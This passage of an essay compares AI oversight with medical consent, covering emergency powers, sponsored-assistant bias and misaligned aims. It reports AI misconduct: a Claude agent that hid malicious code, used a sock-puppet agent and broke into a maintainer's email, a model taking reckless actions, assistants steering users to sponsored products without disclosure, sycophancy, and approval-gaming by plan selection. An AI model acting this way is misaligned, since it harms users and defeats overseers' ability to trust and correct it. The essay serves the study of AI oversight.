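With many agents, there may be nobody in the pharmacist's position. One agent could collect the names of a company's customers, another could match them to addresses, and a third could work out from their purchases who is ill. Each might have permission for its own task from a different person. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that another organisation may hold the records an overseer needs, and that some systems may have too many interacting parts for a human analyst to follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns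 that people can start reviewing by reflex long before anything visibly fails.

A complete record also helps only if someone has said what the steps must not add up to, as the user with the invoices did. Suppose the investment fund's AI buys wheat in ten thousand small lots instead of asking to make one enormous purchase. Each lot is routine and could be resold the next day, so a system that sorted actions by reversibility would let them all through without human approval. Together the purchases raise the price of bread, and selling the wheat later does not undo the harm to people who went hungry. The fund could prevent this by limiting how much wheat the AI may hold in total, and a program could enforce that limit however fast the AI traded. But someone would have to think of the limit first, and it would not stop the AI from having the same effect by buying up fertiliser and space on cargo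 ships.

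## When a doctor, or an AI, may act before anyone can approve

The investment fund could limit its AI's wheat purchases because it had time to think before trading began. Some emergencies don't allow that time, so medicine has an emergency exception that lets a doctor treat without consent. An AI that protects a computer network or a power grid might need a similar exception, but it would face such emergencies far more often than a doctor does.

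### What a doctor has to establish

In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient without consent only if serious harm is close and the patient is unable to decide. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the treatment need not be lifesaving, as long as waiting for consent could cause significant harm. The GMC tells doctors to presume, even in an emergency, that a conscious patient has capacity, and to ask for consent. The doctor must also be unable to reach anyone with legal authority to decide for the patient, and must have no reason to think the patient would refuse.

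If all this is true, the GMC allows the doctor to give only treatment that is immediately necessary to save the patient's life or prevent a serious deterioration. If there is more than one option, the doctor should choose the one that least restricts the patient's later choices. Once the patient has recovered enough to understand, the doctor must explain what happened and why.

Sometimes a doctor has to act to find out whether there is an emergency. LSU Law Center's *When Does the Emergency Exception Apply?* notes that judges usually describe the exception as covering treatment, but that in practice it also covers tests to see whether the patient needs treatment.

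### The card in Georgette Malette's purse

On 30 June 1979, an ambulance brought Georgette Malette, aged 57, to a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario. She was unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash that had killed her husband. In her purse, a nurse found a signed card in French saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood "under any circumstances", but would accept some substitutes.

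David Shulman, the emergency doctor, knew that Malette's card refused blood. He started with fluids that the card allowed, but when her blood pressure dropped sharply, he gave her blood. About three hours later her daughter arrived and told him to stop, but he refused. Malette recovered very well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and might have saved her life, but ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery.

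Shulman appealed. The card was undated, and he did not know whether Malette still held the same beliefs, whether her family had pressed her to sign, or whether she would have changed her mind on hearing that she might die. He argued that her refusal was not informed, because he had not been able to advise her, and that he could therefore treat her like any other emergency patient.

In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal rejected this argument. The emergency exception assumes that the patient would want help, and a doctor who has read such a card can no longer assume it. Shulman honestly doubted that the card expressed Malette's wishes, but he had no evidence. If he had found real evidence, he could have gone ahead. A doctor also cannot wait for a patient who has refused treatment to pass out and then treat them, which LSU Law Center's *Refusal of Care* describes as battery.

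### Presumed consent, necessity and best interests

Lawyers have justified the exception in several ways, one of which is to presume that the unconscious patient consents. This is a guess about an answer she never gave, and the Ontario judges thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act. On either view, the doctor loses that permission if he knows she would refuse.

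A test based only on the patient's best interests would have favoured Shulman, at least if it measured those interests by the patient's health. In *Re F*, a House of Lords case about sterilising a woman who could not consent, Lord Goff (1989) made best interests one part of a test of necessity. It must be impracticable to communicate with the person, and the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in her best interests. Goff ruled out acting against the person's known wishes, or when someone more suitable is available and willing to act.

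He separated this kind of necessity from public necessity, such as pulling down a man's house to stop the Great Fire of London. A surgeon who amputates an unconscious passenger's leg to free him from a wrecked train harms and helps the same person. Cutting off one district's electricity to save the rest of the grid, as an AI might, is closer to pulling down the house. The AI cannot rely on the residents' presumed consent, because some would object, particularly anyone on a ventilator at home. Like the mosquito release, it would need some form of public authorisation.

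### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the final sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). At 12:32:57, generators near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high. More generators then disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

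Spain had equipment that could have helped lower the voltage, but operators had to switch it on by hand. About 58 per cent of the equipment's capacity was connected at 12:32, and they could not connect the rest in time. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some areas waited up to 16 hours for power to return.

No AI was involved, but an AI that could have operated those switches would easily have met the requirement of serious and imminent harm. It might not have met the requirement that nobody could decide, because the grid's operators were awake and competent. They were like the shipowner in another of Goff's examples, whose captain had to act for him in a distant port because a letter would have taken too long. Goff remarked that modern communications had solved that problem, so captains need the exception less than they once did. AI could make the exception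 more necessary again, because a faster system meets more situations in which its owner's reply would come too late.

The owner's slowness is a good reason for the AI to act in those 24 seconds, but not to treat the owner as incapable of deciding. A superhuman AI might judge that its operators could never understand the grid well enough to decide, but if that counted as incapacity, the exception would cover everything the AI did. The GMC's presumption in favour of the conscious patient is worth keeping here. A company also should not be able to claim that nobody was within reach if it had left the night shift unstaffed and the problem took an hour to develop.

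The rule about known refusals also applies well to AI. Suppose an AI guards a hospital's network, and criminals start encrypting patients' records for ransom. The hospital has told the AI never to disconnect the monitors in intensive care. By the reasoning in *Malette*, the AI should obey even if it suspects that whoever wrote the instruction had not imagined this attack. But the instruction has to be clear. The Ontario judges stressed that the card ruled out a single procedure that ordinary people understand. An instruction to "avoid disruption" would be much less clear about what the AI may not do.

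A refusal also has less moral force when other people bear the consequences. Malette risked only her own life, and the judges noted that the case did not involve protecting anyone else. If a grid company forbade its AI from ever disconnecting its largest customer, the AI might have to black out a town instead, and the company has no right to impose that on the town.

The limit on treatment becomes stricter for an AI. Goff thought a surgeon treating an accident victim should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes, which may be days later. The hospital could probably reach an engineer by telephone within ten minutes, so the AI could isolate the infected computers but would have no excuse for wiping them or paying the ransom before she answered.

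### How the exception could become the rule

Medicine already has trouble keeping the exception narrow. LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* says the main abuse is calling each treatment an emergency when a chronically ill patient can never consent. It argues that such patients should have a legal guardian. Goff took a broader view, holding that necessity also covers lasting incapacity, so a doctor may give routine care, and a carer may dress the patient, without anyone's consent. But he wanted doctors to ask a court before sterilising such a patient, partly because of fears that carers might choose the operation for their own convenience.

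An AI that works in milliseconds is in a similar position every day, because its operators can never answer that quickly. LSU's approach suits it better than Goff's. People can foresee a situation that keeps coming up and appoint someone to decide in advance how the AI should respond, much as hospitals do with standing orders. The exception would then cover only situations nobody had foreseen.

Even rare mistakes add up at this speed. Suppose an AI checks a grid for danger once a second and wrongly detects an emergency in one check out of every million. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the AI would declare about 32 false emergencies a year. If the grid also had one real emergency a year and the AI caught it, about 97 per cent of the AI's emergency actions would be mistakes.

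An AI allowed to act without approval in an emergency would gain that freedom by declaring one, as a doctor does. A hospital policy published by Adventist Bioethics requires the doctor to record and sign an opinion that emergency care was necessary, which at least gives others something to check. In Malette's case, a surgeon and several nurses could see that she was critically ill. But if only the AI can interpret the signs of an attack, its declaration is the only evidence that an attack occurred. An AI with aims of its own could exploit this, and so could a criminal who learned what makes an honest AI disconnect a hospital.

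### How stock exchanges pause trading

Stock exchanges have given machines a very limited emergency power. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell 9 per cent in about ten minutes and then quickly recovered. Part of the danger came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at CME, a Chicago exchange, paused trading for five seconds in a widely used contract on the S&P 500 share index. According to FIA, a futures industry body, new orders could arrive during the pause and be matched against the waiting stop-loss orders.

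CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the rally that followed. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. That pause is certainly too short for most people to reconsider an investment, and many of the new orders probably came from other programs.

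Circuit breakers for the whole American stock market give people more time. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent it stops for the rest of the day. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes the halt as a few minutes in which investors can step back and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Halts have remained rare. TD Ameritrade (2020) counted one use before 2020, in October 1997, and then halts on four days in March 2020.

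Stock market circuit breakers avoid several of the difficulties with AI. A published number triggers them, so the system that halts trading does not decide whether there is an emergency. It can only stop trades, not sell anyone's shares. The shorter halts also end automatically, and investors then make their own decisions. Grid operators could copy much of this by using voltage readings from instruments that the AI cannot alter as the trigger. Setting a trigger for cyberattacks is harder, because no single number distinguishes an intruder with a stolen password from an employee working late.

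### Limiting what an AI may do in an emergency

People could define an AI's emergency powers in advance and have someone independent approve them. Medical research offers a model in trials that test treatments on patients whose lives are in danger and who cannot consent in time. Under the Mayo Clinic's *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Research Procedure*, a review board must approve such a trial in advance, and a physician who has no part in it must agree.

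Powers defined in advance can fail in a new kind of emergency. When the blackout hit Spain and Portugal, both countries had automatic defences that cut off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, found that these defences had activated correctly on its network. But the underlying problem was excess voltage, and the defences could not stop the collapse. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind. A more capable AI with broader powers might have found a response that nobody had written down, and insisting on narrow powers means sometimes losing that benefit.

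Allowing only reversible holding actions would reduce the damage from a false alarm. For example, the AI could freeze a payment but not send the money elsewhere. Its authority could also expire after ten minutes unless a person renewed it. Someone would need to decide what happens when it expires, because automatically reconnecting infected computers could restart the attack. The AI should not be able to renew its own authority by declaring a second emergency.

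Prompt reporting would tell people how often the AI used its powers and whether it had needed to. Doctors owe patients an explanation after emergency treatment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that researchers also owe one to people enrolled in emergency research without consent. The report on an AI's action should rest on records that the AI cannot edit, and someone else should review them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says that experts from two unaffected grid operators led the 49-member panel that investigated the collapse. The panel took about ten months. An AI that acted 33 times a year would have acted more than two dozen times before such a panel reported. Its operators would therefore need a much faster review and a rule that suspends its powers after a few false alarms.

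### When pausing does harm

All these limits favour pausing over other actions, but a pause can make an emergency worse. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that American regulators suspected this had worsened the disruption. A pause can also harm investors who need to trade. E*TRADE, a broker, warns that orders placed during a halt may go unfilled, or go through at a price far from what the investor expected.

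The Spanish blackout is a more serious example. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, which looks cautious because it protects their equipment. But many of the plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection made the next more likely. pv magazine reports that some plants had set their protection to trip at voltages below the regulatory limits. The plants avoided damage, but households and businesses across two countries lost power.

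An AI told to stop whenever it was unsure could do the same thing, especially if thousands of copies became unsure at once. The safest default depends on what the AI controls. A suspicious bank transfer can usually wait until morning, but a ventilator has to keep running. Engineers would have to choose the default for each system before an emergency, and test what happens when many systems pause together.

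## Whether consent protects against an adviser who profits from the advice

An engineer who chooses an emergency default for a ventilator usually earns the same whichever setting she picks, but many advisers have a financial stake in their advice. A surgeon may earn more by operating than by advising against it, and an AI company may earn more when its agent proposes extra work. The patient or user must still agree, but research on doctors' pay suggests that consent protects patients much better when they already know what they need.

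### Why supplier-induced demand is hard to identify

Supplier-induced demand is treatment that a patient would not choose if fully informed, but accepts because a provider who gains from it recommends it. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Evans. It counts treatment as induced only if the doctor steers the patient away from what the doctor believes is best for her. A cardiologist who sincerely overrates stents does not induce demand under this definition, although his patients get the same unnecessary stents.

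Places with more surgeons have more surgery. Surgeons may be persuading patients to have more operations, or they may have moved to places where people needed more. Economists tried to separate the two explanations statistically, by looking for something that affects where doctors settle but not how ill the local people are.

*Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) tested the method on a case where the answer was already known, since obstetricians can hardly talk women into having babies. The method still indicated that they do, partly because it did not properly allow for women who live in one area and give birth in another. Its evidence that doctors induce demand for operations therefore cannot be trusted.

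### What happens when doctors' pay changes

Later researchers looked for events that changed doctors' incomes without changing their patients' health. Gruber and Owings (1996) used the fall in American birth rates in the 1970s, which left obstetricians with fewer deliveries. A caesarean usually pays more than a vaginal birth. Johnson and Rehavi report that Gruber and Owings found that a 5 per cent fall in obstetricians' incomes raised the caesarean rate by one percentage point.

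Obstetricians seem to have been making up for lost income, but a woman who plans to have only one or two children may also be more willing to choose a caesarean. In Taiwan, falling fertility between 1996 and 2004 was associated with more caesareans at the mother's request, but not with more caesareans that doctors considered medically necessary.

Changes in fees give a more direct test. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, adjusts its payments to doctors by region. In 1997 it merged many of these regions, so doctors' fees rose in some places and fell in others for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, found that a 2 per cent rise in fees led doctors to provide 3 per cent more care on average. Fees affected the use of elective procedures, such as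 cataract surgery, much more than the use of treatments that leave less room for choice. The effects on patients' health seemed small, although the estimates were imprecise.

This is good evidence that pay affects treatment, but it does not show that doctors misled anyone. They might have responded to better pay by working longer hours and treating people who had been waiting.

Pay does not always have a visible effect on treatment. *Equalizing Physician Fees had Little Effect on Cesarean Rates* (1996) examines an insurer that began paying physicians the same fee for vaginal and caesarean births, which changed their relative price by 21 per cent. Across 11,767 deliveries in the year before and the year after, the caesarean rate fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 per cent.

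### When the patient is a doctor

If doctors exploit patients' ignorance, they should have less success with patients who are also doctors. Johnson and Rehavi tested this by matching California birth records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed doctors. They compared 3,286 doctors having a first baby with more than half a million other first-time mothers from educated families, and adjusted for age, income, medical risks and many other factors.

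In most hospitals, where a caesarean usually brought in more money, mothers who were doctors had a caesarean rate about 2 percentage points (7 per cent) lower than that of other mothers. The whole difference came from operations that obstetricians recommended after labour had begun, when the guidelines are often vague and the mother has no time to look anything up or ask another doctor.

About 15 per cent of the births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), an insurer that runs its own hospitals and pays most of its doctors a salary. Caesareans cost these hospitals money. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than similar mothers had elsewhere. For mothers who were doctors, the rate was about the same in both kinds of hospital.

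So the financial incentive could push treatment in either direction, and it seems to have changed treatment only for patients who could not judge the advice. Outside the HMO's hospitals, the doctors who gave birth and their babies also had fewer complications, which suggests that the doctors did not need the caesareans they avoided.

Data from Texas make it less likely that doctors had fewer caesareans because obstetricians took special care with colleagues or because doctors had different preferences about surgery. Mothers who were doctors in fields relevant to childbirth had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points below that of other mothers, while doctors in less relevant fields were only about 1 point below. Even among patients of the same obstetrician, mothers who were doctors had 6.5 per cent fewer caesareans.

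Johnson and Rehavi also give a simple model of the obstetrician's decision. Let z be how much a patient needs a caesarean, z̄ the level of need above which surgery is best for her health, π the extra profit from operating, and p the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that she can judge her own need. An informed patient refuses an unnecessary operation and thinks less of the doctor who suggested it. An uninformed patient accepts whatever the doctor recommends. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery when

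z ≥ z̄ − (1 − p)π / 2p

The obstetrician uses the right threshold if there is no extra profit (π) or the patient is certain to be informed (p = 1). If p is 0.5, the threshold drops by half of π. If p is 0.1, it drops by 4.5 times π, and many more women have operations they don't need. In this model, informed patients also give uninformed ones some protection, as long as the doctor cannot tell them apart.

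Patients in all these settings would normally have consented to their treatment. A mother could hear every material risk of a caesarean, as *Montgomery* requires, and still be unable to tell whether her labour had gone badly enough to justify one. Only medical training fully closed that gap in knowledge. Mothers who were nurses had a caesarean rate only about 1 percentage point lower than other mothers, a barely significant difference, and a typical decision aid is unlikely to help patients more than nursing training did.

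### What happens when advisers disclose their interest

If patients cannot judge the advice, they might at least be told to be suspicious of it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure is easy to implement and leaves the decision with the person who receives the advice.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people being advised worse off. They asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose that fact, they exaggerated more. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not by enough.

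Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser who has given a warning may feel morally entitled to push harder, and an adviser who expects people to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found support for both in later experiments.

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In experiments that Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. Once a surgeon has said that he owns a share of the clinic, a patient who turns down the operation may seem to be accusing him of greed. The pressure was weaker when somebody other than the adviser disclosed the interest, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A hospital could easily apply these findings by having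 a nurse disclose the surgeon's share and letting the patient go home before she answers, although a woman in labour cannot delay her decision that way.

Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of those studies made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. In medicine the bias is often unintentional, so a doctor can disclose a payment and sincerely add that it has not affected his judgement. But professional norms and penalties may restrain real doctors more than anything restrained the advisers in the coin experiments. The experiments show that disclosure can backfire, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so in hospitals.

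These results apply only partly to AI. Few people worry about insulting a shopping assistant, so the pressure to comply may be weaker. Software can also exaggerate without feeling morally entitled to. Suppose a company trained an assistant to maximise sales, then added a "Sponsored" label that made buyers wary. Further training would favour stronger pitches that overcame their wariness, even if nobody at the company had asked for them.

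### How AI companies can profit from advice

A company that charges by the amount of computing an agent uses is much like a doctor who charges for each procedure. It earns more if the agent proposes another round of tests. A company that charges a flat monthly fee is more like the HMO, since it saves money when the agent does less. It also needs subscribers to stay, which gives it a reason to build an assistant that tells them what they like to hear. Most of the published tests concern sponsors, so the effect of usage fees or the wish to keep subscribers on the advice is largely a guess.

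OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), these were labelled and appeared below answers for users on the free plan and one paid plan. No company had publicly documented a system that auctioned places inside the answers themselves. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft say advertisements should not influence what their assistants recommend.

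Restricting advertising has a drawback, because advertising revenue helps fund better assistants. In a theoretical model in *Monetizing Intelligence*, when a regulator capped a company's advertising, the company had less reason to invest in quality. Users were still better off overall across the range of caps in the model.

Commissions can influence an agent without any visible advertisement. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's maker has a deal with that seller. If the agent had first asked her to approve the $450 purchase, she might well have done so, since the price was within her limit. She would have known what she was buying and what it cost, but not about the $425 offer. A doctor who concealed a reasonable alternative in this way would fail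 the test in *Montgomery*.

The company that makes a shopping agent may also sell products itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other shops on a user's behalf. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives, and no rule requires AI companies to disclose such conflicts. This is evidence that Amazon has a motive to favour itself, but not that it does so.

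### Tests of assistants with a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 AI models as travel assistants and suggested, but did not order, that they favour the sponsoring airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the expensive flight in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. But a model that seldom favours a sponsor may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does. In a related test, users asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. When Claude Opus 4.5 brought up a sponsored alternative, it left out the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time.

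These simulations show that a company could get this behaviour from most of the models with a few sentences that the user would never see. The researchers wrote the instructions, so the results are not evidence that any company's assistant was steering its customers.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were "sponsored".

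| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

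The accuracy figure is an average across readers. Each reader's score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were promoted, and readers who noticed no bias score zero. Putting sponsored books first made little difference to how often readers chose them, but persuasion nearly tripled that rate. The labels and the warning, which are roughly what a disclosure rule would require, did not reduce the rate by a statistically significant amount.

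The stakes were low. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the rest, and readers who had listened to a persuasive chatbot valued their choice about as much as other readers did. After learning what had happened, about 5 per cent of them switched from keeping the book to taking a dollar. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people would accept something bad for them, though it is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people who have seen a disclosure.

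Asking for alternatives may work better than reading a label. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight test on ten downloadable models and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, but only 1.0 per cent of the time when the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options. For the OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53 per cent to zero.

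That protection is very easy to provide, and it resembles the patient's right to hear about alternatives. It suits flights because a traveller can compare two prices side by side without help. It would be less help to someone who did not know that every option on the list was bad. Maier and colleagues also had users describe money troubles to models whose sponsors were payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 958 of 1,000. A table comparing payday lenders would not have shown those users that they should avoid all of them.

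### Measuring a bias that every user shares

Fee schedules are often public, and doctors respond to them differently, which let economists compare regions where fees rose with regions where they fell. An AI company's commission rates and its instructions to its model are usually secret. If every user consults the same model, there is also no group of users with an unbiased version to compare them with.

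A small bias could therefore last a long time. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million purchases a month and, in one out of twenty, picks an option that costs $25 more than it should. Its users would lose $12.5 million a month, but few people would investigate because most purchases would be fine.

In one way, though, AI is much easier to test than a doctor, because nobody can repeat a woman's labour and change only the obstetrician's fee. Wu and colleagues could repeat a conversation a hundred times, and they also varied the airline's commission and the user's income. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 per cent of wealthier users and 49 per cent of poorer ones. A single traveller could not have discovered that pattern from her own conversations.

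The result also shows that an AI model with the same bias toward everyone can still treat people differently. In Johnson and Rehavi's model, uninformed patients benefit when the obstetrician cannot tell who is informed. An assistant that remembers years of a user's questions could guess very accurately what she doesn't know, and a company could exploit this by giving its worst advice only to the people least likely to notice.

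Outsiders could run tests like Wu's on the assistants people use if companies gave them access to the full instructions and let them switch the sponsorship off. A bias from training would be harder to find, because there might be no version of the model without it to compare against. Testers would then need to know the right answer, which is easy when one flight costs twice as much as another. But if an AI had more expertise in pensions than any economist, testers might be unable to tell advice that slightly favoured its maker from the best advice available.

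## Whether the adviser wants what the approver wants

A pension adviser on commission may steer her clients into worse funds, but she would be appalled if her advice left them unable to buy food. An AI might have no such concern for the people it advises, even if nobody profits from its recommendations. The rules of medical consent do not deal with advisers who lack this concern, because doctors and patients are both human and already agree about a great deal.

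### What nobody has to say before an operation

A patient who asks a surgeon to cure the pain in her hand doesn't have to tell him that she wants to keep the hand, that pain is bad, that her death would matter, or that the cure shouldn't ruin her life. Even when Spence kept quiet about the risk of paralysis, he did so because he knew how much patients would dread it.

Much of the consent process depends on doctors and patients sharing values. A doctor can usually tell which risks are material under *Montgomery* by imagining herself as the patient. Since a description of an operation can always include more detail, as O'Neill observed, someone has to choose what to include. A doctor needs no instructions to mention a possible loss of speech and leave out the brand of the stitches. Because of shared values, doctors also rule out some options before the conversation starts. No surgeon offers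 to treat ordinary back pain by severing the spinal cord, even though that might stop the pain.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the AI works out that the list will shrink faster if appointment letters go out later. It asks a manager to approve "a revised schedule for letters" and accurately forecasts that 2,000 fewer people will be waiting by spring. Some of those 2,000 will have given up or died. The AI would say so if the manager asked where they had gone. But she has no reason to ask, because a human colleague would have rejected the idea or been ashamed to propose it.

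The AI has broken the rule in *Montgomery*, since any reasonable manager would want to know about the deaths. A more detailed rule would not help much, because whoever wrote it would have to list everything people care about, including things so obvious that nobody has needed to write them down.

### Knowing what people value without acting on it

An AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing will know that people don't want to die on a waiting list, but knowing what people want doesn't mean wanting it too. A burglar, for example, knows that his victims value their jewellery. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, as saying in Toronto in November 2026 that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things".

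The AI can be a good adviser without having human feelings. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and one of them could still become a doctor who prescribes painkillers sensibly. The approver needs the AI's knowledge of what people value to affect what it does.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 occasionally took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user had asked. Researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it recognised these actions as transgressive while it was taking them. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 still behaved better than most earlier versions of Claude.

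Paul Christiano, who debated Yudkowsky about predicting consent, described a worse case in the same Toronto lectures. During a safety test earlier in 2026, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share their work, and needed the agreement of the project's maintainer. According to Field, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. One incident cannot show how often agents do this. But the agent seems to have understood that it needed a person's agreement, and it tried to get that agreement by fraud.

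### What training rewards

Christiano helped invent a widely used training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. According to Field, Christiano and Hinton now regard the method as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for getting high ratings rather than for helping people. Helpful answers usually get high ratings, but a model can also raise its ratings by telling people what they like to hear.

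OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, days after releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more.

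Doctors face a mild version of this pressure if patients see optimistic doctors as better communicators, as Weeks and colleagues suggested. But doctors aren't trained on millions of conversations in which pleasing the patient counts as success.

Flattery weakens approval because an approver needs an adviser who will tell her when her own idea is bad. An official who already favours wiping out the mosquitoes may get a long, well-argued endorsement from an AI that would have argued against the release if a colleague who disliked it had asked.

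Christiano's larger warning was that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals are in charge and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the American military. An approver could still say no then, but it would make no difference. The three-year figure is one expert's judgement, and someone could reject it and still accept that high ratings are a poor substitute for help.

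### Submitting the plan that looks best

An AI can undermine approval without flattering or deceiving anyone. Suppose it generates many plans for a hospital and submits the one that will look best to the approver. Each plan has a true value V, but she misjudges it by an error E, so she sees its value as V + E. V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so she overrates plans as often as she underrates them.

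The plan that looks best is probably a good one, but she has probably overrated it too. V and E have the same spread, so on average half of a plan's apparent advantage is real and half is error:

average error of a plan that looks worth s = s / 2

If m is the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning plan looks √2 × m better than average, and she overrates it by half of that, or m/√2. For three plans, m is about 0.85, so the error is about 0.6. The table also shows results for errors that follow a different distribution.

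| Plans the AI considers | How much she overrates the winner (bell-curve errors) | True value of the winner (bell-curve errors) | True value of the winner (heavy-tailed errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

All figures are in standard deviations, and an average plan has a true value of 0. The first row roughly describes the situation of a patient whose doctor offers two or three standard options. She is safer than the row indicates, because those options are standard for reasons unrelated to how they look to her.

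If the approver's errors follow a bell curve, searching through more plans still helps. She overestimates the winning plan by more as the search grows, but the plan's true value rises by the same amount. If she knows this, she can halve each plan's apparent value and be right on average.

This stops working if her errors have a heavy tail, where most are ordinary but a few are enormous. The last column uses a standard example, Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Among a million plans, the best true value is only about 5, while the largest error is typically in the hundreds. The winner is almost always the plan she has overestimated most. Its true value had almost no effect on its selection, so on average it is hardly better than a plan picked at random.

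Real errors could be either kind. People who compare familiar things, such as two designs for a car park, probably make errors closer to the bell curve. A wide capability gap makes a heavy tail more likely, because some plans will have effects that the approver has never thought about. An official who doesn't know that villagers depend on the fish will leave out the harm to them altogether, rather than slightly underestimate it, and a search for the plan that looks best to her will favour plans whose harms she leaves out. Yudkowsky had this danger in mind when he worried about plans that people would approve by mistake.

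One remedy is to search less hard. If the AI picked at random from the best-looking tenth of a large number of plans, the average true value would be about 0.75 with the heavy-tailed errors, however many plans it considered. With bell-curve errors it would be about 1.2, much less than the 3.4 available from a million plans, so an approver who didn't need the protection would give up much of the available value.

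The AI could instead submit the plan it considers best, ignoring how the plan will look to her. Her errors would then not affect its choice. A good doctor chooses a recommendation this way, but the method helps the approver only if the AI's idea of "best" is close to her own.

### Testing an AI's aims

Developers do test what their models are trying to do. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend. The argument drew on experience with earlier models, an analysis of how the current ones were trained, and tests of their behaviour.

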